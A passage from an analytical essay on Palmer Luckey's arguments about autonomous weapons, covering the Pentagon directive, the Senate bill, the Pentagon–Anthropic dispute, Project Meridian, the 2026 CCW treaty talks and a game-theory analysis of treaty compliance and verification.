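The Senate Armed Services Committee had already moved in that direction with its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record how weapons selected targets and collect data on failures and near misses. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

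Read strictly, the requirement that operators be able to intervene goes further than the directive. It would fit Luckey's kill switch but be hard to reconcile with Horowitz's missile or with an armed submarine beyond radio contact. Enforcement could also be a problem, because the bill relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

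The 90 days ended on 3 September. The revision was still pending in late July, when Just Security discussed it, and no new directive appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 text is therefore probably still in force. The Senate bill had not reached the floor in June, and its rules on autonomous weapons do not appear to have become law since.

### Elected officials or company executives

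Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over who could set limits on the model's use. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a contract worth about $200 million, and the military had cleared Anthropic's model for classified work first, according to WBUR (2026). Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request," said its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label it usually reserves for firms from hostile countries, and Amodei said Anthropic would sue. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) reports the dispute and Luckey's view of it.

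Anthropic was willing to work with the armed forces. It continued to negotiate, and Amodei said it had "much more in common" with the department than it had differences. But it wanted a stricter limit than the directive, which lets officials approve fully autonomous weapons.

Luckey told the *New York Post* that such decisions should stay "in the hands of the people". He said that anyone who wants a defence company to go beyond what the law and elected leaders say about whom it works with is asking for a "corporatocracy". His argument relies on the fact that voters can remove a president or a senator but not a chief executive. If a company with vital technology refuses to allow lawful uses of it, its managers are in effect deciding how the country fights. Luckey concludes that a company should accept the limits the government sets and add none of its own.

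However, a company that refuses to supply the military does not decide policy if another company can take its place. OpenAI and xAI both reached agreements with the Pentagon after its talks with Anthropic broke down. Luckey's own example also shows this. He said Google's withdrawal from Maven in 2018 could have led to a world where Silicon Valley executives had more power over foreign policy than the president. But Maven continued without Google, and in 2026 it was recommending targets in Iran.

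Luckey's worry is more serious when one supplier is far ahead of the rest, or when a company could withdraw its software in the middle of a war. Military officials considered Anthropic's model the most advanced and secure for sensitive work, according to WBUR. A contract could address much of this worry by guaranteeing supply for the agreed uses, without requiring the company to permit every lawful use.

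Part of Luckey's argument concerns a separate question, whether the government may restrict sales. He said he would follow the government on whom he "can and cannot sell to", but a government's power to forbid Anduril to arm a certain country does not imply that it may require a company to make a sale. On the engineering, Luckey is closer to Anthropic than the dispute suggests. If chatbots are as unlike the AI that flies a fighter as he says, the military should lose little when a chatbot's maker declines to let it run autonomous weapons.

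Companies also influence policy by choosing what to build. Officials can refuse to buy what Anduril has developed at its own expense, but by then its executives have helped determine which weapons are available.

Which public officials set the limits also matters. Congress has required notices and reports about autonomous weapons, but the main restrictions are in a directive that a deputy secretary approved and that the president could order his officials to rewrite without a vote in Congress. This does not refute Luckey, because an elected president has democratic authority. But Luckey also appealed to legislators, who have so far given companies few limits to follow. His argument gives him a reason to support rules like those in the Senate bill.

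NSPM-11 has made it riskier for a company to add its own limits. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A buyer may reasonably leave a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but the supply-chain-risk label is harder to defend because it treats a disagreement over terms as a security danger.

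### Project Meridian and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Luckey's argument assumes that the government decides what it needs and companies supply it. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth made him a co-director of Project Meridian, the 120-day study of future war. *Musk, Luckey and Gingrich get 120 days to map America's future wars* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the project is to identify the weapons and technologies troops will need and propose ways to develop, test and field them. Its findings are due by 28 January 2027, in a public report with a classified annex.

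Hegseth's memo lists autonomy and AI among the fields that will change war, and Anduril sells both. McQue and Bowman (2026), in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, report that Anduril and Musk's SpaceX could benefit from the recommendations. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, objects that the project puts arms sellers in charge of planning the military's future.

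The objection holds even if Luckey sincerely believes that the country needs more autonomous weapons, because a recommendation to buy them would still increase demand for what he sells. He is frank about such incentives. When his Hoover Institution host asked whether a proposed defence budget of $1.5 trillion was too large, he said he couldn't call it that, because "then I'm liable to get less of it". He also argued that private companies should not develop defences against biological weapons without government supervision, since "someone is gonna follow the incentive". The same reasoning applies to a weapons maker who advises the government on which weapons it needs.

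When Hegseth announced Meridian, he said it was "not about developing new strategies or new policies". If that holds, the revision of Directive 3000.09 is outside Luckey's remit. A study of future weapons also needs people who know how to build them, and officials can reject its advice. But purchases can shape policy. Once a military has bought thousands of drones designed to work without supervision, requiring supervision will be expensive. Outsiders will be able to question the recommendations in the public report, but not those in the annex. The closest Luckey has come to a reply is his advice in May, before his appointment, to distrust him and ask the military, which is less useful now that the military is consulting him.

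Hegseth also announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters with its own budget and purchasing powers, led by a four-star officer. According to Turse, he suggested that it would test weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. Gabe Murphy, an analyst at the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, told Turse that this would cut out oversight that autonomous weapons badly need. The directive defines fielding as operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments", so officials might call a weapon's first use in combat a test and argue that the second senior review was not yet due.

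Only Congress can authorise a new command of this kind. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a Pentagon memo of 30 November plans for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and for officials to consult Congress about its powers by the end of December. The two officials who signed the memo wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Such delegation would be a poor substitute for a vote for anyone who believes, as Luckey does, that legislators should have a say in these decisions.

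## Why he rejects an international ban on autonomous weapons

Luckey's main public remark on arms control comes from his October 2024 talk at Pepperdine University. Gizmodo reported that he accused America's adversaries of waging "a shadow campaign" in the United Nations to trick Western countries into keeping AI out of weapons and defence. According to Common Dreams (2024), he said they use phrases that "sound really good in a sound bite", such as the slogan that a robot should never decide who lives and dies. He answered that slogan with the land mine comparison. He repeated the comparison at TED in April 2025, and Defence Connect took it as a warning to Western countries not to stall the development of autonomous systems. He does not appear to have commented publicly on any particular treaty text or on an agreement with China about military AI.

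In his Pepperdine remark, Luckey claimed that adversaries promote a ban to restrain the West. He also implied that they would keep building the weapons themselves, since otherwise the ban would not be a trick. The two claims are compatible, because a government that plans to break a ban gains most when everyone else obeys it, but they need different evidence. Diplomatic records can show who is promoting a ban. The claim that China and Russia would break one is a prediction, which could be correct even if neither country had ever supported a ban.

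### What the proposed rules would do

International talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Most governments that want new rules would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and few would ban them all. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limiting all others. Many campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control". Their definitions vary, but the standard is stricter than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

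The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), also combined prohibitions with regulation. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, and any use in which the attacker cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the laws of war require. Other autonomous weapons would be subject to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. The software should not be able to change the weapon's mission significantly without a person. People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should destroy or disable itself.

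This draft does not require a person to approve each strike. An officer could still send out an interceptor to operate unsupervised within a set area and time. Even an armed submarine beyond radio contact might comply, if its orders expired after a short time and it then disabled its own weapons. Luckey's criticism of the slogan about robots therefore does not apply to this text, which would permit many of the weapons he defends.

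### How the 2026 talks ended

Eight years of talks had failed to produce a ban by December 2021, with the United States and Russia among the countries opposed, according to Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*. Since then, supporters have used the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, to show how many governments want rules. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, welcomed a resolution that 156 states backed in 2025. On 29 October 2026, 163 states called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel opposed the call, and nine countries abstained, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

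The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. By early September, more than 70 of them accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September, but only after American and Russian diplomats pushed through large cuts on the last day. The Washington Post reported this from documents and three people with knowledge of the talks, and Tan (谭, 2026) summarised its report for China's state news agency in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The cuts removed requirements that weapons operate predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person review AI-identified targets before a strike. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations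 struggled to keep up with the changes.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still described the reduced text as a sufficient foundation for a treaty. The text at least contained an agreed description of the weapons. According to the chair's explanation in an automatic United Nations transcript, that description excludes weapons sent against one particular formation, much as Directive 3000.09's definition does.

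The CCW's review conference then met from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st. A clear majority had backed talks on a binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the proposal at about two in the morning was to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty, but the Associated Press report in ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), describes a similar result. Members will spend two more years on a possible accord, with no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called this a "significant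 achievement".

### Who is promoting a ban

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Washington takes a similar position, preferring guidelines to a treaty because it believes the laws of war already provide a framework. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, quotes a senior diplomat who said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. India and Turkey also favour guidelines.

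China is harder to classify. At the September meeting it supported the "continuous development of rules" and a next step that every member could accept. In 2018 it said that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. But a working paper it submitted that year gave such weapons five characteristics:

- they are lethal;
- no person intervenes or exercises control at any stage of the task;
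- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill regardless of conditions and targets;
- they learn from their surroundings and can expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

In 2022 China used the same characteristics to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, hardly any weapon an army would want qualifies. Roadrunner falls outside the definition because it can return to base. The armed submarine does too, even though nobody can stop it, because it attacks only warships. The laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so China's ban would add little.

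This record gives little support to Luckey's claim of a "shadow campaign". In November 2023, less than a year before he spoke at Pepperdine, the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while Russia voted against it and China abstained. The seven countries that formally proposed negotiations in 2026 were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of which is an American adversary. A secret campaign would not necessarily show up in votes, but the reports of his talk quote no evidence of one. His argument would be stronger if he said that China gets credit for supporting a ban so narrow that it would restrict China almost not at all, though such a ban would not restrain Anduril either.

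Russia's resistance to the word "negotiate" also complicates the prediction that it would ignore a treaty. If signing meant nothing to Russia, it could have accepted the word and carried on building. Its resistance suggests that it expects binding rules to harm its interests, perhaps its reputation or trade.

### The compliance argument

The prediction of cheating does not depend on the shadow campaign. As an argument against joining a ban, it needs four premises:

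1. Autonomous weapons give a country a large advantage over a rival that lacks them.
2. China or Russia would build them in spite of a ban.
3. Other countries could not detect this in time, or could not punish it enough to deter it.
4. The United States would keep its word.

If all four premises are true, joining a ban would leave the United States weaker. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, defends the second and fourth by arguing that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to avoid enforcement. It concludes that rules on AI would hurt the United States more than China. Trade is an imperfect guide, because a country that finds its rival building forbidden weapons can build its own. Some observers also doubt the fourth premise. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes both great powers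 as abandoning efforts to limit AI in war.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", according to BTW Media. The table illustrates the dilemma with invented scores for how well each country does, with the American score first in each cell. "Builds" means that a country either stays out of the ban or cheats on it.

| | China keeps the ban | China builds |
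|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps the ban** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China keeps the ban, the United States scores 4 by building autonomous weapons and 3 by keeping the ban too. If China builds them, the United States scores 1 by building and 0 by keeping the ban. So building is better for the United States whatever China does. China faces the same scores and reasons the same way, so both build and score 1, though each would have scored 3 if both had kept the ban.

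Detection and penalties can change this. Suppose a country that cheats while the other complies has a 50% chance of getting caught, and that sanctions and lost allies would then take 4 points off its score. Its expected score for cheating falls from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by complying. Building is now better only if the other side builds too. On these numbers, the United States should join if it thinks China is more likely than not to comply. If it also had a 50% chance of catching Chinese cheating early enough to build its own weapons and score 1 instead of 0, it should join if the chance of Chinese compliance is above one in three. But if the chance of getting caught is only 10%, the expected score for cheating is 3.6, and building is again better whatever the other side does.

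A treaty can also reduce a country's risk of being the only one to comply. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise require ratification by China and Russia. But either country could then block the treaty by refusing to ratify it.

Luckey might object to the scores themselves. In his TED talk, he presented large numbers of autonomous weapons as a way to deter China from invading Taiwan, and he believes they can spare civilians. Someone with these views would score a world where both countries build the weapons higher than 1 point, and perhaps higher than a world where neither does. He would then oppose a ban even if everyone obeyed it, so better inspections would not persuade him. His case would rest on his claims about deterrence and accuracy rather than on Chinese or Russian cheating.

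### What happened under earlier bans

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the strongest precedent for Luckey's case against a ban. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence in 1992. The convention had no inspection system, so other governments that suspected a violation could not prove it.

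The Soviet violation supports the second and third premises more than the first. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. It would find autonomous interceptors much harder to give up.

The 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers is evidence to the contrary. It prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined. It has no inspectors either, yet no country is known to have used such lasers on a large scale since. Armies gave up little, because they kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. The protocol could separate these from the banned weapons because its ban is based on what a laser is designed to do. The CCW's 2026 description of autonomous weapons is deliberately based on what a system can do. That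 makes it harder for countries to evade by relabelling a weapon, but it also covers many more weapons that armies value.

The treaties banning anti-personnel land mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) show what may happen if supporters now leave the CCW, as Løvold expects. Governments negotiated both outside it, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. The treaties still influenced some countries that stayed out. The United States, for instance, barely used anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. War in Europe then weakened both agreements. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending it anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the land mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Support for the cluster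 munitions ban has not collapsed, and its supporters met in Laos in autumn 2026, according to *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026). But the departures fit Luckey's argument well, because these countries decided it was too dangerous to keep a restriction that Russia, their neighbour, had never accepted.

### Why software autonomy is hard to verify

Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite photographs, but a photograph of a drone does not show whether it needs a person's permission to fire. An inspector could read the drone's code, but engineers could replace it after he left. Few armed forces would let him read it anyway, because an enemy could use the code to learn how to deceive the weapon. Watching the drone in combat would not help either, because an explosion looks the same whether or not an operator approved it.

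Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, proposed a partial solution in 2013. Armed forces would keep a sealed record of every engagement, including the operator's command, and give an international body a digital fingerprint of the record. If an attack looked suspicious, investigators could ask for the record and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. This could expose an army that routinely breaks the rules, but it would not reveal a second operating mode reserved for a major war, the case that worries American planners most.

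The CCW draft instead relied on each state to review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents. Anyone who doubts that China and Russia would police themselves therefore has reason to doubt that such a text would bind them.

Verification is easier for things people can see. Inspectors could count large uncrewed ships and submarines or watch tests at sea, and governments could agree to limit their numbers or keep armed ones out of certain areas. Such limits apply whether or not the vessels are autonomous, so they also restrict weapons that operators control closely.

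### The 2021 commission and its critics

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also opposed a global ban in its final report of March 2021. Congress had created the commission, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. The commission expected that Russia and China would not keep their promises, and it saw no workable way to check whether they did. But it wanted the United States to declare that only human beings may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

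Human Rights Watch had already answered some of these objections. Its 2020 report *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* found models for the parts of a treaty in earlier agreements, including the protocol on blinding lasers. The organisation also argues that a ban creates a stigma that affects even governments that refuse to join. The history of land mines partly supports this, but stigma works best on governments that care about foreign and domestic opinion. It would probably restrain the United States and its allies more than Russia, as Luckey fears.

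Gubrud replied differently in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2014, arguing that supporters of autonomous weapons were recycling the claims that had driven the Cold War arms race, and that the weapons' military power was a reason to prohibit them. He was pointing to the cell of the table where both countries build. If that outcome is as bad as he thinks, he is right that following the compliance argument leaves both sides worse off. This makes a reliable ban desirable, but it doesn't show how to get one.

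### Agreements short of a ban

The compliance argument is strong against a treaty that bans countries from possessing any weapon able to attack without a person's approval, because cheating would bring a large advantage and be hard to detect. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people faces much of the same difficulty, because software that recognises vehicles can learn to recognise soldiers.

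This argument is much weaker against rules a country would want to follow even if its rival did not. The United States gains nothing from a submarine that sinks a destroyer during a truce, so it has reason to put time limits on attack orders whether or not China does. Directive 3000.09 already requires tests and limits for American weapons, regardless of what China requires for its own. An international rule with the same content would prohibit little that the Pentagon now allows, although a treaty would be harder to change than a directive.

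The argument also doesn't rule out specific agreements with China. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can inspect the other's command system, but each has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. Governments could also agree on a hotline for incidents between uncrewed ships, since little would be lost if the other side failed to answer.

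Political will for even modest agreements is low. Only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain in February 2026 signed a non-binding declaration on military AI, and both the United States and China declined, according to Pandey (2026), in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. In 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI similar to one it had supported the year before. It objected to an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Luckey's argument cannot justify opposing even a non-binding declaration, because such a declaration does not stop anyone from building a weapon.

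American and Russian diplomats removed the requirement of predictability in September, and Luckey's argument gives little support to his government here too. If AI for weapons can be as predictable as he says, American companies could meet such a requirement without giving up an advantage, even if China and Russia ignored it.
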